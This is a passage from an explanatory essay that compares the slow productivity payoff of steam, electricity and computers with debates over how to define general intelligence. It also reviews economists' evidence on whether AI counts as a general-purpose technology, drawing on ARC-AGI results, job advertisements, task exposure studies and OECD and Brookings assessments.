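Productivity gains came later still. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a puzzle that became known as the Solow paradox. American total factor productivity had grown by about 1.4 percent a year between 1929 and 1966, but by only 0.04 percent a year from then until 1989. The economic historian Paul David answered Solow in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). He compared the computer with the dynamo, or electric generator, and argued that the United States was partway through a long reorganisation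 like the one that had followed electrification.

Ten years later, David (2000) returned to the argument in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* and attributed part of the delay to how firms used personal computers. In the 1980s, personal computers with general-purpose software replaced systems that suppliers had designed for particular jobs, such as newspaper production. Personal computers gave individual workers better-looking reports and new kinds of charts, but did little to change how groups of people worked together. Many firms used them partly as terminals for the old mainframe, much as factories had earlier used electric motors to turn their old shafts.

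Crafts is less inclined to see a paradox. Computing equipment earned only 3.3 percent of American business income in 1974–90, and a technology with such a small share can't add much to growth, however good it is. He argues that computers had made a large contribution early compared with steam. The two explanations are compatible, since Crafts explains why economists should have expected little at first and David explains why firms got less from each computer than they might have.

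They disagree more about how far the comparison with electricity holds. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that the price of computing fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had. Some economists considered such differences a reason to ignore the earlier history. David objects that users buy the services of a computer and its software together, and newer software uses up much of the extra speed. One estimate found that the price of computer services fell by 7.9 percent a year in 1987–93, while the price of electric power fell by 7.0 percent a year in 1899–1948. But the comparison depends heavily on the periods chosen, since in 1892–1902, when electricity was at a comparable early stage, its price fell by only 1.3 percent a year.

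David also found that computers and factory motors spread at nearly the same rate. Between 1899 and 1914, the share of factory power that came from motors on the factory floor rose by 26.2 percent a year. Between 1979 and 1997, computers' share of the services that American businesses got from their equipment rose by 26.4 percent a year. His data on computers stopped in 1992 and he extrapolated the rest, which makes the match less impressive.

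Whichever price series is right, cheaper computers did not produce a productivity boom before the mid-1990s. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that falling prices can even slow adoption, because a firm may wait if it expects next year's computer to be much better for the money.

### Six causes of delay

David gives a long list of what a new general-purpose technology requires, including new buildings and equipment, new skills, new forms of organisation, new kinds of legal property, new regulations and new habits of mind. The three histories suggest six causes of delay:

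1. **Early versions were poor or costly.** The steam engines of 1800 used too much coal for most owners to give up their water wheels. Early electric motors seldom reached one horsepower until Frank Sprague developed better ones in 1885. This obstacle shrinks as the technology spreads, since, as Stokey (2021), in *Technology Diffusion*, explains, early users help to make adoption cheaper for later ones.

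2. **Existing equipment was still worth running.** Suppose an old steam-powered factory costs 10 a year to run. An electric factory would cost 7 to run, plus 5 a year to pay for the building and motors. The owner of the old factory compares 10 with 12 and keeps it. Someone building from scratch would also have to pay for the steam factory, at perhaps 4 a year, and so compares 14 with 12 and chooses electricity. Electricity companies did find it easier to sell to firms that were building new factories. One shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts, turned by an electric motor, until 1962.

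3. **Users had to co-invent.** Factory owners had to devise new layouts, and toolmakers had to redesign machines that they had always built for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their models for individual motors, and a textbook of 1928 still described machines with built-in motors only as a trend.

4. **Workers and managers had to learn.** In 1891 engineers were still comparing steam and electricity by the cost of turning a line shaft. It took about another decade of meetings and trials for many of them to accept that the gain in output mattered more. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers, with free engineering help, because customers did not get the productivity gains automatically. With computers, the learning kept starting again, since each new generation of software took time to master.

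5. **Suppliers had to build networks and infrastructure.** In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919 they bought the electricity for 57 percent of it from power companies. Alternating current, which can travel long distances cheaply, and large steam turbines had made central power stations economical in the meantime. Small manufacturers could rarely afford their own generators, so many had to wait for the power companies.

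6. **Rules and institutions had to adapt.** American states began regulating electricity companies as local monopolies in about 1907, a quarter of a century after Thomas Edison first sold electric power. The evidence is thinnest for this cause. David includes law and regulation in his list, but none of these histories measures how much time they cost.

Agrawal and colleagues find throughout the research on general-purpose technologies that co-invention costs differ between firms, so a steep fall in price may do little for some users. Suppose two firms would each gain 100 from a computer system that costs 60. The first would also need to spend 30 on new software and procedures, and the second would need to spend 95. The first firm buys the system because its total cost is 90, but the second does not because its total would be 155. If the price of the system falls to 10, the second firm still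 does not buy it, because the total would be 105.

Steam's delay came mostly from the first cause. Replacing a water wheel with a steam engine left the shafts and belts in place, and Devine notes that it required far smaller changes in factory design than electricity did. The second, third and fifth causes were all important for electricity, and the third and fourth were important for computing.

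The causes also overlapped. While power companies were building their networks, toolmakers were redesigning lathes and old factories were wearing out. We therefore can't assign each cause its own share of the forty years that electrification took. Redesigning lathes sooner would have done little for a factory without affordable electricity.

### The productivity J-curve

Several of these causes involve work that official statistics don't record as investment. Statisticians count a machine as an asset when a firm buys it, but they usually count only the wages when staff spend a year designing new procedures and training one another. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed that this omission can make measured productivity fall at first and rise later, a pattern they named the productivity J-curve.

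Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units of output a year. To adopt a new technology, it has 10 of them spend two years redesigning its methods, while the other 90 produce 90 units a year. In the third year, all 100 work in production again and produce 115 units with the new methods.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | From year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| New methods created each year, valued at cost | 0 | 10 | 0 |
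| Recorded productivity | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Productivity with the new methods counted | 100 | 100 | about 111 |

Recorded productivity drops by 10 percent, although everyone is working as productively as before, because the statistics leave out what a tenth of them are making. Later the statistics overstate the firm's productivity gain. By the third year the firm has an unrecorded asset that cost 20 to create. If that asset must yield 4 a year to cover its wear and a normal return, the firm is using inputs worth 104 to produce 115, a gain of about 11 percent. The statistics show 15 percent because they count the return on two years of redesign as a productivity gain.

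For a whole economy, the size and timing of the dip depend on how many firms are reorganising at once. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996) model industries that adopt a technology one after another. Each adoption starts its own two-phase cycle, and sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence. The economy might therefore show a long period of mediocre growth instead of one clear dip.

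The J-curve fits the later rise in the historical data better than the early fall. In Devine's figures for American manufacturing, output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about 50 percent in the next ten years. But it had already fallen by almost a quarter by 1889, when electric motors supplied less than 1 percent of factory power, so electrification can't explain the start of the fall. Computing has the same problem, since American productivity growth began to weaken several years before the first microprocessor. Firms may well have made large unrecorded investments in both periods, but something else was slowing productivity too.

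Measured productivity would also fall if the redesign were a failure. In the first two years, a firm that is inventing better methods has the same productivity statistics as one that is wasting the time of 10 employees.

### Differences between countries

All these figures come from Britain and the United States, which led the world in these technologies. Most companies in most countries are well behind the frontier and are mainly concerned with acquiring better technologies that already exist (Comin and Mestieri, 2014).

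Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag varied a great deal between countries and between technologies. It was shorter for newer technologies.

Unlike the eighty years for steam or the forty for electricity, these lags run from a technology's invention to its adoption in a given country. Adoption can come long before most firms there use the technology or the country's productivity rises. On a graph of a country's use over time, later adoption shifts the curve to the right, and lighter use lowers it. Comin and Mestieri later found that, over two centuries, poor countries narrowed the gap with rich ones in how soon a technology arrived but fell further behind in how intensively they used it.

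Differences in wages are one explanation for light use. As Stokey notes, many new technologies save labour and require capital. Wages differ enormously between countries, so a machine that costs 5,000 a year and replaces one worker saves money where the worker earns 30,000 but loses money where the worker earns 3,000. Such a machine could be on sale everywhere within a year of its invention and still not be worth buying for most of the world's employers.

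Among countries that did not export computers, the level of schooling also had an important effect on how many they imported, according to a study by Francesco Caselli and Wilbur John Coleman that Stokey (2018) describes in the slides *Technology Diffusion*. The study found a marked shift over time as well, which Stokey attributes to computers becoming better and cheaper.

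## What makes a problem-solver generally intelligent?

People had to design the new factory layouts, lathes and office procedures that earlier technologies required. A machine with general intelligence could, in principle, do some of that work. AI researchers have been trying to build such a machine since the 1950s, but they still disagree about what would count as one.

### Means-ends analysis

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) described a program that solved mathematical problems and presented it as a theory of how people solve them. They acknowledged that such a program fits only one class of situations, and that someone has to modify it for another. With their General Problem Solver, from the same period, they tried to overcome this limit by keeping the problem-solving method separate from the information about any particular problem.

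The program used means-ends analysis. It compared its current position with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation did not yet apply, the program set a smaller goal of reaching a position where it did.

A short logic puzzle illustrates the method. P, Q and R stand for statements that may be true or false, and the task is to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" using a fixed list of rules.

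| Current expression | Difference from the goal | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P, then Q) | The two halves are in the wrong order | Swap the parts on either side of "and" |
| (if not P, then Q) and R | The left half has "if… then" where the goal has "or" | Replace "if not A, then B" with "A or B" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the parts on either side of "or" |
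| (Q or P) and R | None | |

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces the program's record of this puzzle. The record runs to sixteen goals because it includes a dead end. To remove the "if… then", the program first tried a rule that applies only to expressions already containing "or". It would have had to produce an "or" first, which was no easier than the problem it already had, so it dropped that goal and tried another rule.

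Nothing in this method is specific to logic. In a river-crossing puzzle, the differences are the travellers still on the wrong bank and the operations are boat trips. The program's method was general, but a person had to formalise each new puzzle for it by deciding how to write down a position, listing the permitted operations, and specifying which operations reduced which differences. For the manager whose deliveries arrive late, formalising the problem would be most of the work, since nobody has a list of the possible states of the business or of the moves that lead from one to another.

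### A score over every computable environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns this definition into a formula. After each of the agent's actions, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The definition does not require anyone to explain the problem to the agent, which has to discover from experience what earns a reward.

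In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, a player who keeps count will eventually notice and change the guess.

The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

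- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. (It has nothing to do with the payoff π in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model.)
- **μ** is an environment, and **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
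- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- **Υ**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

The environments are weighted because there are infinitely many of them, and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, which would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

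The weighting penalises specialists heavily. Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10, giving them weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the complex environment but none in the simple one scores about 0.001. A crude learner that earns half the reward in the simple environment and none in the complex one scores 0.0625, or 64 times as much. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a very basic program that records which actions have earned rewards. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

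Nobody can calculate this score exactly. Finding the shortest program that describes something requires checking every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general procedure can identify which ones. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test, which can only estimate the score.

The choice of weights is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to choose the weights. The objection is serious because the weights largely determine which agent scores highest, and the environments that matter to a hospital or a shipping firm are not especially simple. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score very well, since much of the human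 brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

### Learning new skills efficiently

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed judging intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Two people might play a card game equally well, one after three hands of practice and the other after three thousand. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's measure. A developer can give a program almost any single skill with enough data or hand-written rules, so that skill is little evidence of how the program would handle something new.

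Chollet's tests, known as ARC-AGI, are meant to measure this. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), consists of short games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the objective. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time.

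To keep the games new, the designers avoided numbers, letters and familiar symbols. They also checked for pairs of games that were too alike. A sign of this was a single program that could solve both games and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions. Beyond the introductory level, they required that a million random moves not be enough to win.

AI systems have improved very quickly on all three versions:

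| Test | Date | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 contest | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 contest | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 contest | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2026 contest | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026, leading models | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% or 100%, depending on the set-up |

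*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85 percent on the second test in that year's contest, and that the winner of a separate contest on the third test scored 72.56 percent with a system that runs offline.

The paired scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The higher scores came with an adapter for OpenAI's models, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes them to the adapter. That attribution is fair when comparing models. But the adapter isn't tailored to any particular game, so the system still had to work out each game for itself, which the General Problem Solver never did.

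The scoring also counts only moves in the game, although the foundation lists data, time, computing power and risk as resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly. A model can therefore reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Astra used few moves to score 62.7 percent, but this cost $26,000. People can solve most of the games in a few minutes each.

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A perfect score on a set of grid games falls well short of that. The psychologist Gary Marcus made the same point when OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Astra as AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but expected many failures on open-ended tasks, where the system can't easily check its answers. Another problem is that models are familiar with the older tests.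 The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code in its reasoning without being given it, and believes that leading models had trained on large amounts of similar material.

### Definitions based on paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Of all the definitions, this comes closest to the economists' idea of a general-purpose technology, because that work is spread across most industries. But a technology can be used everywhere without outperforming anyone at a whole job.

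Narayanan and Kapoor consider the definition useful for thinking about AI's impact, but argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that it describes the state of the world more than the AI system. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society allows it to run large experiments on people. If not, the system can't do the researcher's job, however capable it is. The human work that AI is compared against also changes, because people shift to other work as machines take over some of their tasks.

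By this argument, it is hard to declare AGI on the day a laboratory finishes a model, but models can still be tested on samples of real work, as in OpenAI's GDPval. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra, which left it unclear whether the model met the company's own definition of AGI.

Profit is a worse measure of general intelligence than the work a system can do. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) rejects such definitions because narrow technologies, such as the iPhone, can also earn billions.

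### Definitions based on human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare AI with "a well-educated adult". They use a theory that psychologists based on more than a century of testing people to divide human thinking into ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total score. The table gives their scores for two OpenAI models, one from 2023 and one from 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
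|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 received the maximum score in mathematics and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Users could partly make up for this by giving the model long documents at the start of each task, but somebody would have to keep those documents in order. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds hide the weakness rather than remove it.

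Adding up the ten scores lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which Hendrycks and colleagues admit can mislead. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that count weak areas more heavily. One is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which lowers GPT-5's total from 57 percent to zero.

The theory behind these tests assumes that someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on the others, which is true of people. Psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this literature. The pattern in people lets an employer infer a good deal about an applicant from a few tests, but GPT-5's uneven scores are a reason not to make the same inference about a machine.

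The framework does not cover motor skills or touch. It also leaves unclear whether a system passes if it performs well only when prompted, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. This omission is deliberate, since one of them is Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who helped develop the productivity J-curve.

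Researchers at Google DeepMind grade AI on both the breadth of its abilities and its level of performance, instead of setting a single pass mark. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the researchers' 2025 update placed current systems at "emerging AGI" but not yet "competent AGI".

### The objection that no intelligence is general

The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects the assumption behind all these definitions that intelligence can be general. In a talk in Paris transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized". Fast Company (2025) later quoted him as arguing that people are general only over the problems they can imagine, and that there are many problems they can't imagine.

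In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no method of searching for the best of many options beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. This is one of the "no free lunch" theorems, and a simple guessing game gives a similar result. Imagine a row of three lights, each red or green, and a player who sees the first two and guesses the third. Of the eight possible rows, two begin with red and red, and one of those ends in red and the other in green. The other three openings split the same way, so any rule for guessing is right on exactly half of the eight rows. Guessing that patterns will continue succeeds on the orderly rows but fails on just as many others.

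*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, adds evidence from human weaknesses. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, yet it is no longer hard to write a program that beats him. The paper concludes that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much less bad than the rest. Evolution made people good at moving, seeing and planning because their survival depended on these skills.

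Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reports that he accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

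The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no solver outperforms another when averaged over all possible problems, but this average gives a meaningless jumble as much weight as an orderly world. Most of the problems in it have no pattern to find, and nobody is paid to solve them. The problems that arise in factories, hospitals and law firms share a great deal of structure, and a solver that is general over those is general enough for any economic purpose. The theorem also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's formula, which does not weight all environments equally.

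Much of the remaining disagreement is about terminology. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, which many other researchers would call AGI. Their more practical claim is that a specialised system will usually beat a general one built with the same resources. If so, firms may prefer to have a separate system built for each job. However, a general system can also use specialised ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a language model that plays mediocre chess but can play better than any human by downloading and running a chess program.

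### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor treat generality as a matter of degree. They argued in 2024, in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task has fallen in steps, which they call the ladder of generality. The table applies a simplified version of the ladder to one task, sorting a company's complaint letters by subject.

| Step | What a person has to do |
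|---|---|
| Special-purpose machine | Design and build a letter-sorting machine |
| Programmable computer | Write a program with rules for each subject |
| Machine learning | Label thousands of letters and train a model on them |
| Pre-trained model | Adjust an existing language model with far fewer labelled letters |
| Model trained to follow instructions | Describe the subjects in a sentence or two |

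The General Problem Solver ran on a programmable computer. People didn't have to write a new method for each puzzle, but they still had to describe the puzzle formally. A model that follows instructions accepts an informal description.

Narayanan and Kapoor said that an unknown number of steps remained before AI could do any economically valuable job as well as any human. They were also inclined to think that language models could do little beyond what was in their training data, and saw virtually no chance that making the models bigger would be enough for AGI. Results on the ARC-AGI tests count against their view of what language models can do, but less against their claim about size, because the ARC Prize Foundation credits the progress to models that reason at length before answering. It found that in March 2026 models without this ability still did poorly on the first test.

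The ladder measures the effort of getting a computer to perform a task, which is only part of what users have to do. A company that can get its letters sorted with a one-sentence instruction must still decide who answers them and what to do about a recurring fault. Those decisions are closer to co-invention than to programming, and a machine would need abilities well beyond letter-sorting to take them over.

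### Who does the adapting

A general-purpose technology and a general intelligence both end up being useful for many things, but they differ in who makes them useful.

| | Do most industries use it? | Who adapts it to a new task? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | Engineers and the firms that use it |
| General Problem Solver | No | A person who formalises the problem |
| Human worker | Yes, but as labour and not as a technology | Largely the worker |

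Electricity is a general-purpose technology, but it is not intelligent. The General Problem Solver shows that a program can be designed for generality without becoming a general-purpose technology. In principle, it could work on any problem that someone had put into the right form, but putting real problems into that form took so much work that the program had little economic use.

Human workers are generally intelligent and employed in every industry, but they are not a technology, because no supplier designs better workers each year or sells copies of them at a falling price. Workers need training, but they do most of the learning themselves.

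The main difference is that a general-purpose technology becomes widely used after others adapt to it, while general intelligence is the ability to do the adapting. Whether a machine with that ability would spread faster depends on what else slows adoption.

People did the adapting for steam, electricity and twentieth-century computers, so history has no example of a technology that spread through most industries while doing its own adapting. Adapting also takes several abilities, and a machine may have only some of them. A system with a perfect score on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure might be able to design a new factory layout, but the measure doesn't cover physical skills, so people or other machines would still have to move the lathes.

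## Does today's AI count as a general-purpose technology?

A machine can be a general-purpose technology even if people do all the work of adapting it, as they did with electric motors. It only has to be useful in most industries, keep improving, and make it more worthwhile for its users to invent things. Economists have looked for these characteristics in job advertisements, lists of work tasks, patents, surveys and records of chatbot use. Most conclude that AI has them or is likely to. But the evidence that AI is improving and could be widely useful is much stronger than the evidence that its users are inventing much with it.

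### Job advertisements

Economists usually recognise a general-purpose technology decades after it appears. Tests based on patents often count how many later patents cite an invention, and those counts mean little until about ten years have passed. *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) uses job advertisements as an earlier signal, because firms advertise for people with a skill before those people have invented anything. It draws on 202 million American advertisements from 2010 to 2019 and compares 21 technologies that the consultancy Gartner had listed as emerging, including machine learning, robotics, blockchain and 3D printing.

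| Criterion | Measure | Machine learning in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use | How evenly the advertisements were spread across industries | Fifth, behind telecommunications, robotics, cloud computing and a type of software design |
| Continuing improvement | Number of advertisements for research jobs | First |
| Continuing improvement | Research jobs as a share of all its advertisements | Over 10 percent, well above the other common technologies |
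| Invention by users | How evenly the research jobs were spread across industries | First |

They measured evenness with the Gini coefficient, which is better known from studies of income inequality. It is 0 when every industry has an equal share and close to 1 when one industry has nearly everything.

This ranking makes machine learning a more likely general-purpose technology than blockchain, but it has no threshold for qualifying as one, because nobody knows how electricity or the computer would have scored at the same age. The research measures are also imprecise, since a biology laboratory that wants someone who knows machine learning may only intend to use it, just as most biologists use microscopes without improving them.

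The result also depends heavily on the year. In 2010 only telecommunications stood out, and machine learning was still too concentrated in a few industries to look like a candidate. Its commercial promise became clear two years later, with AlexNet. Writers also often apply the label too early. They had already called blockchain, nanotechnology and 3D printing general-purpose technologies, mostly because so many people were interested in them, but all three did poorly in the 2019 ranking.

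### Tasks that language models could speed up

The job data stop three years before ChatGPT's release. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much work language models could speed up. It uses a US government database that divides about 1,000 occupations into 19,265 tasks, such as emailing customers to confirm an order. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. A task counted as directly exposed if a chatbot alone could do this, and indirectly exposed if someone would first have to build more software around the model.

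| Tasks counted | Share exposed, human raters | Share exposed, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly exposed | 15% | 14% |
| Directly exposed, plus half of those indirectly exposed | 31% | 35% |
| All exposed | 47% | 56% |

On the middle measure, about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed.

Language models could therefore be useful across most of the economy, but mainly after someone builds software for the purpose. A chatbot alone covers about one task in seven, and added software raises this to about half. The difference roughly indicates how much co-invention the technology needs. The raters did not have to consider who would build the software or whether anyone would pay for it, and Eloundou and colleagues do not forecast when people will adopt it. They test mainly for wide use and say much less about invention by users.

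Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the raters knew the models better than they knew the jobs. The totals are also more reliable than the individual ratings behind them. People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed 81 percent of the time, but two raters who each marked a random 15 percent of tasks as exposed would agree about 75 percent of the time.

Records of actual use gave the estimates some support. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, sorted 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot by the work activities they resembled. Most occupations included some activity for which people were using the chatbot. The occupations where it seemed most applicable were largely those that Eloundou and colleagues had expected (the two measures had a correlation of 0.73). Use also became more varied, with 20 kinds of activity making up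 three-quarters of what people wanted help with in January 2024 and 28 kinds by September. But someone who asks a free chatbot to explain a contract may be a lawyer, a tenant or a student, so these conversations are better evidence of what the technology can help with than of which industries have adopted it.

### Generative AI and the three criteria

More recent studies concentrate on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, computer code and other material. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025), a review of the early evidence written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found that generative AI "has considerable potential to qualify". Some of the evidence comes from the OECD's worldwide patent counts for 2000 to 2023. PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*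 reports that these include 32,780 generative AI patents for software, 5,994 for life and medical sciences and 1,420 for banking and finance. Inventors were working in many fields, though software was far ahead, and a patent does not show that anyone used the invention.

The fullest assessment is *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), by four economists at the Brookings Institution and the US Federal Reserve. They call the case for generative AI as a general-purpose technology "compelling", but find the evidence uneven across the criteria.

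They are most confident about continuing improvement. Productivity rises only when the same spending achieves more, so a higher test score does not count if the developer got it simply by spending more. Progress was fast even by this standard. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a comparable model about every eight months through 2024, and the price of a given amount of computing power on Nvidia's graphics chips fell from $1,163 in 2007 to $20 in 2024.

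They found that wide use was the hardest criterion to establish, because few firms other than large corporations had adopted generative AI by 2025. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, their peer-reviewed update from spring 2026, reports that use had risen, but a Census Bureau survey that March found that only about 17 percent of American firms used any kind of AI.

Their evidence of invention by users is weaker than it first appears. Many of their examples are inventions by the AI companies themselves, such as ChatGPT, Google's NotebookLM and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, but the theory is about what users such as banks, hospitals and factories invent. Some examples from application sectors are older than the technology in question. JPMorgan Chase, for instance, was already using its contract-reading software in 2017. The 2026 update lists reorganisation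 by users as an open question and calls the evidence "suggestive".

Timothy Bresnahan, one of the two economists who developed the theory, had a similar doubt about machine learning. Baily and colleagues report his finding that in early 2018 it had hardly spread beyond internet giants such as Amazon, Google and Netflix, which used it largely to match customers with products and to improve their user interfaces. In 2024 he added that most early adopters had needed little further invention, because they had been digital from the start and could replace older software with machine learning or use it for tasks nobody had done before.

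Bresnahan's evidence predates generative AI, which has spread to many more people. His point still matters because a technology can be widely used without its users inventing much. An accountant who drafts emails with a chatbot adds to the adoption figures even if the firm works exactly as before.

None of these tests requires general intelligence. Baily and colleagues state that generative AI does not need to reach AGI to be a general-purpose technology. They add that a machine proven able to do every human task might still cost too much to use, just as physicists can turn lead into gold but only at a prohibitive price.

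### The light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope

Baily and colleagues compare generative AI with three older inventions. The light bulb helped people see their work and avoid accidents, so output per hour rose as workplaces installed it. Once nearly all of them had it, there was no further gain. The dynamo, a general-purpose technology, led to other inventions, such as the rearranged factory, and each brought its own gain as it spread. The microscope was an invention in the method of invention, meaning that it made research more productive.

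Suppose output per hour starts at 100 and would grow by 1 percent a year without any of these inventions. A light bulb adds a total of 10 percent to output over the first ten years. A microscope makes every researcher 50 percent more productive. If the growth rate equals the number of researchers multiplied by what each contributes, growth rises from 1 percent to 1.5 percent a year.

| Year | Neither invention | Light bulb | Microscope |
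|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 110.5 | 121.5 | 116.1 |
| 20 | 122.0 | 134.2 | 134.7 |
| 40 | 148.9 | 163.8 | 181.4 |

With the light bulb, growth is almost 2 percent a year for a decade and then returns to 1 percent, leaving output 10 percent higher than it would have been. The microscope raises output less at first, but its effect matches the light bulb's after about twenty years and keeps growing. A dynamo is like a series of overlapping light bulbs, so growth stays high as long as new uses keep arriving.

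The microscope stays ahead only if new ideas remain as easy to find as old ones. If each discovery makes the next one harder, growth gradually falls back towards 1 percent unless research tools keep improving. The 1 percent may also include the effects of earlier technologies. Baily and colleagues warn that the gains from machine learning and older computing may be fading. If so, generative AI would have to replace those gains just to keep growth at its current rate.

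### The invention of a method of inventing

Economists studied this kind of invention long before they applied the idea to AI. Baily and colleagues trace the term to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead in 1925. The standard example is hybrid corn, which the economist Zvi Griliches wrote about in 1957. Breeders had learned to cross strains of corn to reliably produce vigorous plants. This gave them a repeatable procedure for breeding a variety for each locality, rather than a single better variety. Griliches called it "the invention of a method of inventing".

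Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, applied the idea to deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. They point out that a research tool may be useful in only one field. Genetically engineered mice changed medical research, for example, but are no help in designing aircraft. Their classification keeps the two properties separate:

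| | Limited range of uses | Potentially general-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Does not change how people do research | Factory robots | Self-driving vehicles |
| Changes how people do research | Software for analysing brain scans | Deep learning |

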